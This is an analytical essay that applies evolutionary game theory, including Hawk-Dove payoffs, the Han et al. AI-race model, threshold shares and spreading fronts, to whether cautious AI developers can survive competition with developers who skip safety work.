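# Whether cautious AI developers can survive competition with expansionist ones

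## What it means for caution to survive competition

Companies and governments that build artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how much speed they will give up for safety. Suppose one company spends six months testing a new model for dangerous abilities and fixing what it finds before release, while a rival starts selling a comparable model in the first week. For half a year the rival gains the customers and the revenue, and it can spend that revenue on its next model. Can careful companies survive in such a market, or does competition eventually eliminate them? People ask a similar question about states over the next few years, about AI agents that might one day act on their own behalf and, over a much longer period, about the settlement of space.

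A *cautious actor* is a company, state or AI agent that gives up some speed, growth or territory to lower a risk or protect something it values. An *expansionist actor* takes the fastest available route to more capability, resources or territory. Both terms describe conduct, whatever the motive. A company that tests for six months because it fears lawsuits is cautious, and one that hurries because its founders think the technology is safest in their hands is expansionist.

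Whether caution can survive competition is only in question when caution puts a developer at a disadvantage. If six months of testing improved a product enough to raise its lifetime sales, a hurried rival would have a selfish reason to test too. The hard cases are those where the benefit goes mostly to other people or comes too late to help the company that did the testing.

"Survive" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a cautious company still exists, with staff, money and something to sell. It can mean that cautious companies keep a stable market share, so that if they hold a fifth now, they still hold about a fifth in ten years. Or it can mean that cautious actors still influence how the most powerful systems turn out and who controls them.

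A cautious developer can survive in one sense and not in another. A company that doubles its revenue while its market grows tenfold loses four-fifths of its market share. A careful developer might sell software to hospitals at a steady profit for decades and have no influence on AI development at the frontier. A company could also go bankrupt after persuading a government to make its testing methods compulsory, and other developers would still have to use them.

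### Selection without biology

Competition can select one way of doing business over another without anything like genes. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) explains that firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led them there. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An onlooker who knows where the petrol is can predict which road will still carry traffic, though no traveller planned anything. If the petrol were on another road, different travellers would keep going. Similarly, AI developers survive if they have whatever it takes to stay in business, and a new law or a change in what customers will pay for could in principle eliminate the fast companies instead of the slow ones.

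A firm also has to beat only its actual competitors. As in a race, Alchian wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". A company that spends six months on testing keeps its relative position if every rival does the same, but it loses ground to any rival that tests for less time.

Competition changes an industry through imitation as well as through the replacement of failed firms. Alchian argued that under uncertainty, firms copy whatever the visibly successful ones have in common. Mailath (1997), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, likewise describes successful behaviour spreading both because markets eliminate the alternatives and because people copy what works. Imitation matters a good deal here because a careful company can drop its testing programme in an afternoon and survive under the same name, with the same staff, but without its caution.

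A strategy can spread through an industry without any company going bankrupt or changing its strategy. When investors and customers move their money, one company grows faster than another, and its strategy accounts for a larger share of the industry. Alchian gives a similar example of plants that end up on the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster.

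A winning strategy isn't necessarily a good one. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If enough players start, chance alone can produce a long unbroken lead, so the success of any one AI company, fast or slow, is weak evidence about its strategy. If the leader is fast, rivals may well copy its speed whether or not speed put it in front.

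The standard equation for these processes is the *replicator dynamic*. Let x be the share of actors using a strategy, F the average payoff to that strategy, and F̄ the average payoff across the whole population. Then

dx/dt = x (F − F̄)

so a strategy that earns more than the average gains share and one that earns less loses it. As Sandholm (2009), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, points out, one can read the same equation as natural selection or as the imitation of successful opponents. The imitation version asks little of anybody. In the rule given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), each player picks another at random, compares their last payoffs and, if the other did better, switches with a probability proportional to the gap.

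Under this equation, a strategy that nobody uses has x = 0 and stays there, since there is nobody to copy. An industry in which everyone is cautious could therefore remain cautious simply because nobody has tried the alternative. Whether its caution is secure depends on what happens when a developer tries it.

### Invasion and evolutionary stability

*Invasion* is the spread of a strategy that starts rare in a population using another strategy. The word implies no hostility, and cautious actors can invade a population of expansionist ones. An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is a strategy that, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. The idea comes from two biologists, Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, who wanted to know why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death. Write E(A, B) for the payoff to an actor who uses strategy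 A against an opponent who uses B. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative B,

1. E(A, A) is at least as large as E(B, A), and
2. where those two are equal, E(A, B) is larger than E(B, B).

The conditions come in this order because invaders start out rare. While they are few, almost everyone's opponent is an A, so payoffs against A determine which strategy does better. Meetings with another B matter only if those payoffs tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives an equivalent definition, in which a stable strategy has an *invasion barrier*. This is a share of the population, greater than zero, below which any group of invaders does worse than the incumbents. The barrier may be low, so a strategy that withstands a start-up may have no defence against an entrant that arrives with a third of the market.

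A stable strategy can leave everyone worse off than an unstable one. In Sandholm's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Here, cooperation represents testing and defection represents skipping the tests. Cooperation fails the first condition for stability because a lone defector among cooperators earns 3 while they earn 2. Defection meets it because a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while they earn 1. The stable population is therefore the one that skips the tests, even though its members get half of what they would get if everyone tested.

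These calculations assume a *well-mixed population*, in which every actor is equally likely to compete with every other. The chance of meeting a strategy then equals its share of the population, so if 30% of actors are expansionist, each contest has a 30% chance of being against one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that location, social ties and group membership often make real encounters less random. AI companies that serve different customers under different governments are hardly well mixed either, though the assumption is a convenient starting point.

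### Restraint as part of a mixture

A strategy can persist even if it fails the stability test. The usual illustration is the Hawk-Dove game, which simplifies the contests of Maynard Smith and Price to two strategies. (Their own simulation had five, and its stable strategy was "Retaliator", which escalates only in reply to an attack.) Two animals want the same resource, worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A Dove displays and withdraws if the other attacks. Two Doves share the resource, while a Hawk that meets a Dove takes all of it. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C through injury.

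Let V be 4 and C be 10. Two Hawks then average (4 − 10)/2 = −3 each, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| a Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| a Dove | 0 | 2 |

In a population of Doves, a lone Hawk earns 4 per contest while the Doves around it earn 2, so Hawks invade and restraint is not evolutionarily stable. But in a population of Hawks everyone averages −3, and a lone Dove, which always runs away, gets 0, so Doves invade too. The shares stop changing when Hawks make up V/C, or 40%, of the population, because both types then earn the same. A Hawk averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a Dove averages 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If Hawks rise to 60%, they earn −0.2 against the Doves' 0.8, and their share falls. If they drop to 20%, they earn 2.6 against 1.6, and their share rises.

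Doves therefore keep a stable 60% share of the population, but everyone averages 1.2 per contest instead of the 2 they would get if all were Doves. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) conclude more generally, in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, that the stable strategy in contests between evenly placed opponents is likely to be mixed. A 40% rate of fighting could mean that 40% of the animals always fight or that every animal fights 40% of the time. Among companies the difference would be considerable, because in the first case three firms out of five would be reliably careful, while in the second every firm would cut corners on two projects out of five.

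The damage that Hawks do to each other protects the Doves. If an injury lowered a Hawk's payoff by 5 instead of 10, the Hawks' share would be 80%. If it lowered the payoff by less than 4, a Hawk would do better than a Dove against either opponent, so the Doves would disappear. The protection would also fail if each fight between Hawks hurt every animal in the population equally. All payoffs would fall by the same amount, so the Hawks would keep their advantage and restraint would die out, however terrible the fighting became.

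Whether cautious developers survive therefore depends heavily on who is harmed by recklessness. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users, whereas climate change threatens all parties together. If they are right, AI is closer to the ordinary Hawk-Dove game. An accident that spread well beyond the company responsible would bring AI closer to the version in which the Doves die out.

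### How well the method fits AI developers

Dove is an imperfect stand-in for a careful company, since a company that spends six months testing enters the contest late rather than withdrawing from it. It is also unclear what the payoffs should measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an objective quantity, such as money, that everyone wants more of and that can be compared between actors. For AI developers this could be revenue, computing power or technical lead, but a company can gain on one while losing on another. The same article reports a more general complaint that modellers can produce nearly any result by adjusting the dynamics and the starting conditions. A model can show that caution would persist under given assumptions, but whether those assumptions hold is an empirical question.

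The definitions of stability above assume very large populations, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. In small populations, luck can make a weak strategy dominant or wipe out a strong one, so Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, had to redefine stability for them. They found that a finite population can favour cooperation. A single player who starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move can invade a finite population of defectors, with a probability that corresponds to a net selective advantage. Han's (2023) model of an AI race, in *Evolutionary game theory*, uses methods for finite populations but still assumes 100 development teams. If one of five companies changes strategy, the share using each of the two strategies shifts by 20 percentage points, so no invading strategy can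 be rare.

AI developers also plan ahead, and they know who their rivals are. *Evolutionary Games in Economics* (Friedman, 1991), by contrast, introduces evolutionary games as models of "repeated anonymous strategic interaction". Mailath calls the players in such models naive because they do not see that their own behaviour may affect what opponents do later, and they typically ignore the possibility that opponents are adjusting too. A company that promises to pause if its rivals do is trying to influence them, which a naive player would not think to do. Foresight lets companies negotiate a common delay, but it also lets a company that expects the others to rush decide to rush first, so it does not clearly favour caution.

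The most serious difficulty is that one event may end the contest. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, a win was worth 60, a serious injury −100, and a retreat without injury 0, because an animal that backs off can try again another day. Hawk was not stable with those numbers. They then considered a species whose members fight only once in their lives, with all their reproductive success at stake. Retreating then also scores −100, and Hawk became the best strategy. They noted that Hawk would also become stable if each dangerous move had a 90% chance of causing serious injury instead of 10%, because whoever struck first would then have the advantage.

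A developer may believe that the first company to reach some level of capability will settle the outcome permanently. That developer sees a single contest, so holding a stable share over many rounds doesn't matter, and survival means still having influence over the outcome when the race ends. This belief may be wrong. Han and colleagues describe AI development as often winner-takes-most, but they also criticise existing models of competition for focusing too heavily on winner-takes-all races. Open and proprietary systems might coexist, with different specialities and prices, and a company that lost six months on one model could then compete with the next.

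## How large a share of developers must be cautious

A lone Dove among Hawks does better than the Hawks around it, so restraint can spread in the Hawk-Dove game even when it is very rare. Restraint spreads less easily in a race to finish a technology first, because a slow developer can lose the whole prize to a fast one. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of this kind between AI developers. We can use its payoffs to calculate what share of developers must be cautious before caution does better than haste.

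Each race is between two developers, which may be companies or countries. In every round, a developer either follows safety precautions at a cost c or skips them at no cost and moves s times as fast. The race takes W rounds for a developer that always follows the precautions and W/s rounds for one that always skips them. The two developers divide a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish also wins a prize B, which is far larger than b, and they split it if they finish together.

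Skipping safety carries two risks. A developer that always skips it has a probability p_r, the setback risk, of losing everything it has earned, and one that skips it in half the rounds has half that probability. In any round, somebody may also expose an unsafe developer, with probability p_fo, and its product then earns nothing for that round. The single-round payoffs, before any setback, are as follows.

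| Payoff in one round to | against a safe developer | against an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| a safe developer | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) b/(s + 1) + p_fo b − c |
| an unsafe developer | (1 − p_fo) sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²) b/2 |

Han and colleagues usually set b to 4, c to 1 and s to 1.5. If nobody exposes unsafe developers, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. When an unsafe developer faces a safe one, the unsafe developer earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. Skipping safety therefore earns a developer 1.4 more per round whatever its rival does, so only a setback can make it a mistake.

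A developer's payoff over a whole race also includes the prize. The term r(S,U) is what a safe developer earns in one round against an unsafe one, and the terms for other pairs follow the same pattern.

| Average payoff per round to | against always safe | against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| always safe | B/(2W) + r(S,S) | r(S,U) |
| always unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + r(U,S)) | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + r(U,U)) |

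The prize terms in the bottom row contain s because an unsafe developer collects the prize after fewer rounds and so earns more of it per round. The top-right entry has no B because a safe developer never wins the prize against an unsafe one, even if the unsafe one has a setback.

Developers in a population of 100 then imitate more successful ones, and very occasionally one tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculate the share of time the population spends using each strategy over a very long run. They also include conditional safety (starting safe, then copying the rival's last choice), but it makes little difference when the prize is near, because a developer that plays safe for even one round falls behind an unsafe rival for good.

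The results depend on how the prize per round, B/W, compares with the ordinary market, b. If the prize B is 10,000 and the race takes W = 100 rounds, B/W is 100, and an ordinary market worth b = 4 per round hardly matters. If the race takes a million rounds, B/W is 0.01, and the ordinary market is nearly all that matters. A round has no fixed length, so "near" and "distant" describe the size of the prize per round relative to the ordinary market, not the calendar time until the race ends.

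### When the prize is near

When the prize is near, we can drop b and c and measure payoffs in units of B/W. Let q = (1 − p_r)s, the speed advantage multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Two safe developers get 1/2 each, and two unsafe ones get q/2 each. When a safe developer competes with an unsafe one, the safe developer gets 0 and the unsafe one gets q.

If everyone is safe, developers do better on average than if everyone is unsafe whenever 1/2 is larger than q/2. That means q must be below 1, or

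p_r > 1 − 1/s.

What imitation leads to is another matter. Han and colleagues ask which of the two strategies is *risk-dominant*. Of two stable strategies, this is the one that does better when half the population uses each. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, explain why it matters: in a large population, the risk-dominant strategy is also the one with the better chance of taking over from a single user. In an evenly divided population a safe developer averages 1/4, from half its contests at 1/2 and half at 0. An unsafe one averages 3q/4. Safety is therefore risk-dominant when q is below 1/3, or

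p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the boundaries are setback risks of 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78 is what Han and colleagues call the compliance zone, where developers do best by being safe and imitation favours safety. Below 0.33 is the innovation zone, where developers earn most by skipping safety and imitation leads them to skip it. In the dilemma zone between the two, developers would earn more if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. At a setback risk of 0.6, for example, q is also 0.6, and developers average 0.5 if all are safe and 0.3 if all are unsafe, but an unsafe developer gets 0.6 against a safe one.

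Han and colleagues call the average payoff "social welfare", though it includes only what the developers earn. At a setback risk of 0.3, a population of unsafe developers averages 0.525, against 0.5 for a safe one. The unsafe population is therefore 5% better off by this measure, even though three in ten of its developers lose everything. If setbacks also hurt customers or bystanders, safety becomes better for society at a lower risk than 1 − 1/s, but the risk at which imitation starts to favour safety stays the same. The true dilemma zone would then be wider than the published one.

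### The threshold share

Risk dominance is a yes-or-no test at a share of one half. Han and colleagues do not report the share at which caution starts to pay, but it follows from the same simplified payoffs. Suppose a fraction x of a large, well-mixed population is cautious. A safe developer wins half the prize against each safe rival and nothing against the others, so it averages x/2. An unsafe developer averages xq + (1 − x)q/2, which equals q(1 + x)/2. Caution pays better when x is larger than q(1 + x), so the *threshold share*, the fraction of cautious actors above which caution pays better than expansion, is

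x* = q/(1 − q).

| Setback risk | s = 1.1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6% | 8% | 11% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 43% | 67% | no share suffices |
| 0.7 | 49% | 82% | no share suffices | no share suffices |
| 0.6 | 79% | no share suffices | no share suffices | no share suffices |

Imitation spreads caution if the share of cautious developers is above the threshold and eliminates it if the share is below. The threshold is very sensitive to the setback risk. At s = 1.5, it rises from 18% to 82% when the risk falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Han (2023) concedes that data for estimating the risk of cutting corners and the gain from it usually don't exist early in a technology's development, so nobody could use this table to determine the required share for real AI companies.

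A population of cautious developers can resist a rare unsafe entrant only if the threshold is below 100%. This requires q to be below 1/2, so p_r must exceed 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 when s = 1.5. This splits the dilemma zone in two. When p_r is between 0.33 and 0.67, a developer does better by skipping safety even if all the others are cautious, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Persuading more developers to be cautious then changes nothing unless the payoffs change as well. When p_r is between 0.67 and 0.78, a large enough group of cautious developers could persist, but it has to include more than half of the population.

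A population of unsafe developers is harder to invade than a population of cautious ones. A lone cautious entrant meets only unsafe rivals and wins no prizes, so it fails even at a setback risk of 0.95. Restoring b and c gives the entrant some ordinary income, which changes this result slightly. In a race of 100 rounds with a 50% chance of exposure in each round, a cautious entrant can succeed once the setback risk passes about 0.98. At setback risks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the share of developers that must be cautious falls by a few points, to 14%, 39% and 79%.

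Selection favours safety above 0.78 only in the long run, which here is far longer than any industry lasts. At 0.8, a single cautious developer among 99 unsafe ones does worse than they do, and it continues to do worse until about 40 developers have become cautious through luck or experiment. With the imitation strength that Han and colleagues use for their main results, its chance of converting the whole population is less than one in a trillion, compared with one in a hundred if payoffs made no difference. The long-run calculation favours safety because an unsafe developer has even less chance of taking over a safe population. Over a period that matters to AI companies, a population stays unsafe if it starts with fewer than about 40 cautious developers and stays safe if it starts with more.

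The threshold also depends on whether speed brings the prize sooner or only wins the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) keeps the speed advantage of 1.5 and the round payoffs of 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2, but its race ends at a random time, after nine rounds on average, and the leader then takes a single prize of 100. Being faster therefore still wins the race but doesn't bring the prize forward. Two safe developers can expect 59 each. Before accounting for setbacks, two unsafe developers can expect 68 each, and an unsafe developer facing a safe one can expect 121.6, leaving the safe one with 5.4. A safe population then resists invasion by unsafe developers once the setback risk exceeds 0.51, and an unsafe population stops resisting invasion by safe ones above 0.92. At a risk of 0.6, where no share of safe developers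 was enough before, 68% is enough.

The choice of payoffs therefore depends on what AI developers are racing for. The original payoffs fit better if developers are racing for a stream of profits that starts when the work is done, but the single prize seems closer if they are racing for a permanent position that somebody will eventually occupy.

### When the prize is distant

In a race of a million rounds the prize all but vanishes from the payoffs, and developers live on the ordinary market. Developers are then better off if all are safe when

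p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)).

The speed advantage does not affect the boundary, because two equally fast developers split the market equally. With b = 4, c = 1 and no exposure, the boundary is a setback risk of 0.5. Safe developers earn 1 per round and unsafe ones earn 2, but a setback risk of 0.5 reduces the unsafe developers' expected earnings to 1. Imitation favours unconditional safety over unconditional haste when r(S,S) + r(S,U) exceeds (1 − p_r)(r(U,S) + r(U,U)), which here requires a setback risk above 0.64.

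In this regime, caution can also spread from a single developer if the setback risk is above 0.7. A safe developer that loses to a faster one still earns 0.6 per round, which above that risk is more than unsafe developers average against each other. With the same payoffs, the threshold share of cautious developers is about 38% at a risk of 0.65 and 83% at 0.6. When the prize is near, the threshold is 18% even at a risk of 0.9.

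Exposure helps cautious developers by taking a round's income from an unsafe developer and giving the whole market to a safe rival. Han and colleagues find that it can make imitation favour safety even where developers would earn more if all were unsafe. With a setback risk of 0.35 and a 40% chance of exposure in each round, a safe developer earns 1.56 against an unsafe opponent, while an unsafe one earns 1.09. Against a safe opponent, they earn 1 and 0.94. Safe developers earn more in both cases, so safety spreads from any starting share. But developers average 1 if all are safe and 1.09 if all are unsafe. What a safe developer gains from an exposed rival, the rival loses, so exposure helps safety spread without raising the average.

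Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases regulators should encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less. This advice follows from their measure of welfare, but applying it to AI would be rash. In the example, developers gain 9% on average but 35% of them lose everything, and the calculation leaves out harm to anyone else.

Part of this zone also depends on a doubtful entry in the payoff matrix. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one skips safety in every round after the first, yet Han and colleagues give it no setback risk in that contest. They therefore find that imitation favours conditional safety over haste at any setback risk above 0.25, well below the 0.5 at which developers gain from safety. Under their own rule, which makes the risk proportional to the share of unsafe rounds, the boundary rises to 0.5 and the apparent excess of caution disappears. Later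 versions of the model would justify the entry by allowing only a winner or joint winner to have a setback, but that restriction makes little sense in a race that nobody is about to win. When the prize is near, the entry makes no practical difference.

Which regime applies depends partly on what developers believe. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), the journal version of the paper, points out that belief in a race for supremacy can have consequences that make the race real. A company that expects a decisive breakthrough next year has the same reason to cut corners whether or not it is right.

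### Who loses and who gains from a setback

In the basic model, the setback ruins only the developer that took the risk. Han, Leibo and colleagues defend a similar assumption on the grounds that an AI developer is more exposed to failures of its own systems than a nuclear power is to unintended harm from its own arsenal. The assumption is reasonable for a faulty product that drives away customers or a security breach in the company's own network, but much less reasonable for a system that escapes its developer's control.

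Han and colleagues checked this in the 2019 paper by letting a setback also take a fraction of the safe rival's earnings, anywhere from none to all. Sharing the damage leaves the boundaries unchanged when the prize is near, but makes haste more common when it is distant. If the safe rival also loses everything, the setback risk at which imitation favours unconditional safety rises from 0.64 to 0.74, again with no exposure.

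The near-prize result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize and so loses almost nothing more in a shared setback. A proper test of the assumption needs a disaster in which developers lose more than they have earned from the race. Suppose a setback also makes both rivals lose an extra B/W per round. At a setback risk of 0.6 and s = 1.5, the threshold then falls from an impossible level to 38%, because pairs of safe developers avoid the disaster and every pair with an unsafe member is exposed to it. If a disaster in any pair struck all 100 developers, they would all lose the same amount and the threshold would again be impossible to meet.

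Economists also disagree about shared disasters when they model developers as planners rather than imitators. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) considers two players who each decide when to deploy an AI system that has a small chance of ruining both. Ruin lowers a player's payoff equally whether that player goes first or waits, so it cancels out of the decision. A larger catastrophe therefore doesn't deter either player, and it widens the range of conditions under which they deploy at an expected loss. Liability that falls only on the player who deploys does deter deployment, as does an agreement to share the prize.

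*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels there is also a "pacing" equilibrium, in which the leader pauses to let safety knowledge or its rival catch up. When the risk is high, only pacing remains an equilibrium. A large enough shared risk therefore restrains both firms even though they care only about profit.

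Fudenberg and Koh differ from Tan on whether a developer's own restraint makes the disaster less likely. Fudenberg and Koh treat the danger as depending on the most advanced system in existence, so a leader that pauses reduces it at once. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and the rival will continue regardless, so a developer that waits gives up the prize without reducing the danger. Tan also cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable if the players choose before the race begins and the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of going first. A developer with a clear lead is probably closer to Fudenberg and Koh's situation, and one that is level with several rivals is closer to Tan's. Fudenberg and Koh find that even where pacing is possible, it is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their internal progress from each other.

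Imitation alone can't produce this kind of restraint, because a disaster that ends both firms' profits leaves no successful rival to copy. Developers have to foresee the shared danger and act before there is any record of success or failure.

Another assumption works against caution, and it may matter more than who bears the damage. In the near-prize payoffs, the prize disappears if the leader has a setback, so a cautious developer gets nothing when its reckless rival fails. Fernández Domingos and Han keep this rule. The result changes if the prize instead passes to whichever developer remains, and two unsafe rivals have setbacks independently. With s = 1.5 and a setback risk of 0.8, a lone cautious developer then averages 0.8 against unsafe rivals, who average 0.27 against each other. There is no longer a threshold share. Above a setback risk of 0.67, caution spreads from any starting point.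 Between 0.54 and 0.67 the two strategies coexist, as Hawks and Doves do, and below 0.54 the unsafe strategy takes over.

An unsafe developer's failure helps careful developers only if they can still take over its market. If a company's unreliable model drives away its hospital customers, a competitor that tests its models better can win them. But the careful company would gain nothing by having waited if the failure led governments to ban such models, or if the unsafe company had already become too powerful to challenge.

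### A handful of companies

The shares in the table above are for a large population. With only five companies, each competing with the other four in turn, the required share is much higher because a cautious company can't be its own rival. If two of the five are cautious, each of them has one cautious rival out of four, while each unsafe company has two. For s = 1.5, cautious companies do better than unsafe ones at a setback risk of 0.9 only when at least two of the five are cautious (40%, against 18% in a large population), and at a risk of 0.8 only when at least four are (80%, against 43%).

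At a risk of 0.7, even four cautious companies out of five are too few. When all five are safe, they average 0.5. If one starts to cut corners, its average falls to 0.45, while that of the other four falls to 0.375 because each now loses one of its four contests. The defector is worse off than before but still ahead of the others. A company that foresaw this and cared only about its own profit would stay safe, but companies that copy the current leader would start cutting corners too.

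Real AI companies may also compete all at once for one prize. Han and colleagues extend their model to races between N developers, in which the safe ones win a share only if all N are safe. Developers as a group still do better with safety when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, but imitation favours it only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(N H_N s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

For two developers, this reduces to the earlier formula. For five, with s = 1.5, the boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94. As N grows, the boundary approaches 1 and the compliance zone shrinks toward nothing, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which is enough to take the prize from the rest.

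The threshold share rises even faster. A cautious developer's N − 1 rivals are all cautious with probability x^(N − 1), so under the simplified payoffs, caution has the higher payoff when x^(N − 1) exceeds q(1 + x + … + x^(N − 1)). At a setback risk of 0.9 and s = 1.5, the required share is 18% in races between two developers, 52% between three, 74% between four and 87% between five. These figures still assume that each race draws its contestants from a large population. If the five companies in a race are the only ones that exist, four cautious companies win no prize as long as the fifth is unsafe, however great the risk it runs.

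Having more companies in the race also makes safety harder to afford between prizes. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) use the N-player payoffs and, for every group size, fix the market's total payoff per round (b) at 4 and the cost of precautions (c) at 1. Two safe companies earn 1 each per round after paying for precautions. Five safe companies get only 0.8 each from the market, so each loses 0.2 per round until the race ends. These losses would disappear if the market grew in proportion to the number of companies.

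Pham and colleagues had AI language models play the game in groups of three to five. The share of unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. This is weak evidence against the formula, because the models chose their moves in response to prompts rather than by imitating whoever had earned most. Some models also lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs, even though they could recite the rules.

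## Whether clusters of cautious actors can hold out or spread

The threshold shares above apply to a well-mixed population. But cautious developers may serve the same kind of customer or work under the same government. If so, they face each other more often than their share of the population suggests, and a small group of them could do well in a mostly expansionist population.

Biologists call this *positive assortment*. Restrained individuals are always at risk from unrestrained ones with a competitive edge. Nahum, Harding and Kerr point out in *Evolution of Restraint* (2011) that most explanations of how altruism survives include some positive assortment.

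We can add it to Han and colleagues' race with a near prize. Suppose that in a fraction a of contests, clustering guarantees that both developers use the same strategy, and that the other contests pair developers at random. If a is 20% and a tenth of developers are cautious, a cautious developer has a cautious rival in 28% of its contests and an unsafe developer has one in only 8%. As before, q is the speed advantage multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. The threshold share becomes

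x* = (q − a)/((1 − a)(1 − q)),

which reduces to the earlier q/(1 − q) when there is no clustering. The figures below are for a speed advantage of 1.5.

| Setback risk | no clustering | a = 20% | a = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | any share suffices | any share suffices |
| 0.8 | 43% | 18% | any share suffices |
| 0.7 | 82% | 57% | any share suffices |
| 0.6 | no share suffices | no share suffices | 50% |

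Once a is larger than q, even a tiny minority of cautious developers does better than the unsafe majority. Without clustering, a developer at a setback risk of 0.6 does better by skipping safety, no matter how many others are cautious. Strong clustering creates a threshold that cautious developers could reach. When the setback risk is below 0.33, clustering doesn't help, because two unsafe developers who face each other do better than two safe ones.

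This calculation treats the amount of clustering as fixed. But a cluster has an edge where cautious developers compete with unsafe ones, and developers near the edge may change sides. Whether the cluster lasts depends on which way the edge moves.

### Two kinds of front

Imagine a very large number of developers spread along a line, each competing with its neighbours and copying those that do well. Let x be the share of cautious developers at a given place. This share changes as developers there switch strategy and as strategies arrive from nearby, at rates described by two constants.

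- r is the rate at which a difference in success changes the local shares. It is high if developers copy successful rivals within months and low if they take decades.
- D measures how readily strategies move from place to place, as staff change jobs or companies open offices elsewhere. If strategies typically travel twice as far in a year, D is four times as large.

Some strategies do better than the alternative at any density, even when almost nobody uses them. The geneticist Ronald Fisher, and independently Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov, worked out in the 1930s how an advantageous gene of this sort spreads. Far ahead of the main body there are a few isolated carriers. They multiply at rate r without needing any company, so the smallest seed is enough. A front whose leading edge thins out in proportion to e^(−kz), where z is distance, travels at a speed of Dk + r/k. A gene that starts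 in one place settles down to the slowest such speed, which is

2√(rD).

If copying becomes four times as fast, the front moves twice as fast. Fisher's formula can underestimate the speed of a strategy that does much better when it is common. *Pulled, pushed or failed* (2022) examines gene drives, which are engineered genes that nearly all offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so they can spread even if they harm their carriers. In its simulations, fronts travelled at Fisher's speed when the gene reduced its carriers' fitness by up to about 35%. Between 35% and 50%, they travelled faster because growth behind the front helped push it forward.

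A strategy with a threshold share spreads differently. Isolated users at the leading edge do badly, so it can advance only if enough users arrive from behind to lift the next place above the threshold. The equation for the local share is

∂x/∂t = D ∂²x/∂z² + r x(1 − x)(x − x*),

where the first term on the right is movement between places and the second is local imitation. The second term is negative below the threshold and positive above it. To find the speed, suppose that the front keeps its shape as it moves and that its slope at every point is −k x(1 − x). Substituting this into the equation gives k = √(r/2D) and a speed of

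√(rD/2)(1 − 2x*).

*Demographic feedbacks can hamper the spatial spread of a gene drive* (2021) has the same formula, but in terms of how much the gene reduces fitness instead of the gene's threshold. The front's speed is positive if x* is below one half and negative if it is above. This is because a developer near the middle of the front has cautious neighbours on one side and unsafe ones on the other, so about half its rivals are cautious. If caution is advantageous even when fewer than half of a developer's rivals are cautious, developers at the front become cautious, and the front moves into unsafe territory.

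The definition of risk dominance also uses a share of one half, so caution spreads exactly where it is risk-dominant. For near-prize races with s = 1.5, that means a setback risk above 0.78.

### The AI race as a moving front

Han and colleagues' near-prize payoffs happen to fit this equation. The difference between what a safe and an unsafe developer earns is (1 − q)(x − x*)/2, so r is proportional to 1 − q. The following illustration combines the two. It appears in neither literature, and nobody has tested it on AI developers. The kilometres stand for any kind of distance between developers.

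Suppose that at a setback risk of 0.9, where the threshold share is 18%, cautious actors advance 10 km a year. At a risk of 0.8, where the threshold is 43%, they advance only 2 km a year. At 0.7, where the threshold is 82%, they retreat about 8 km a year. At 0.6, haste is the better strategy at any density, and by Fisher's formula hasty actors would overrun cautious territory at about 21 km a year.

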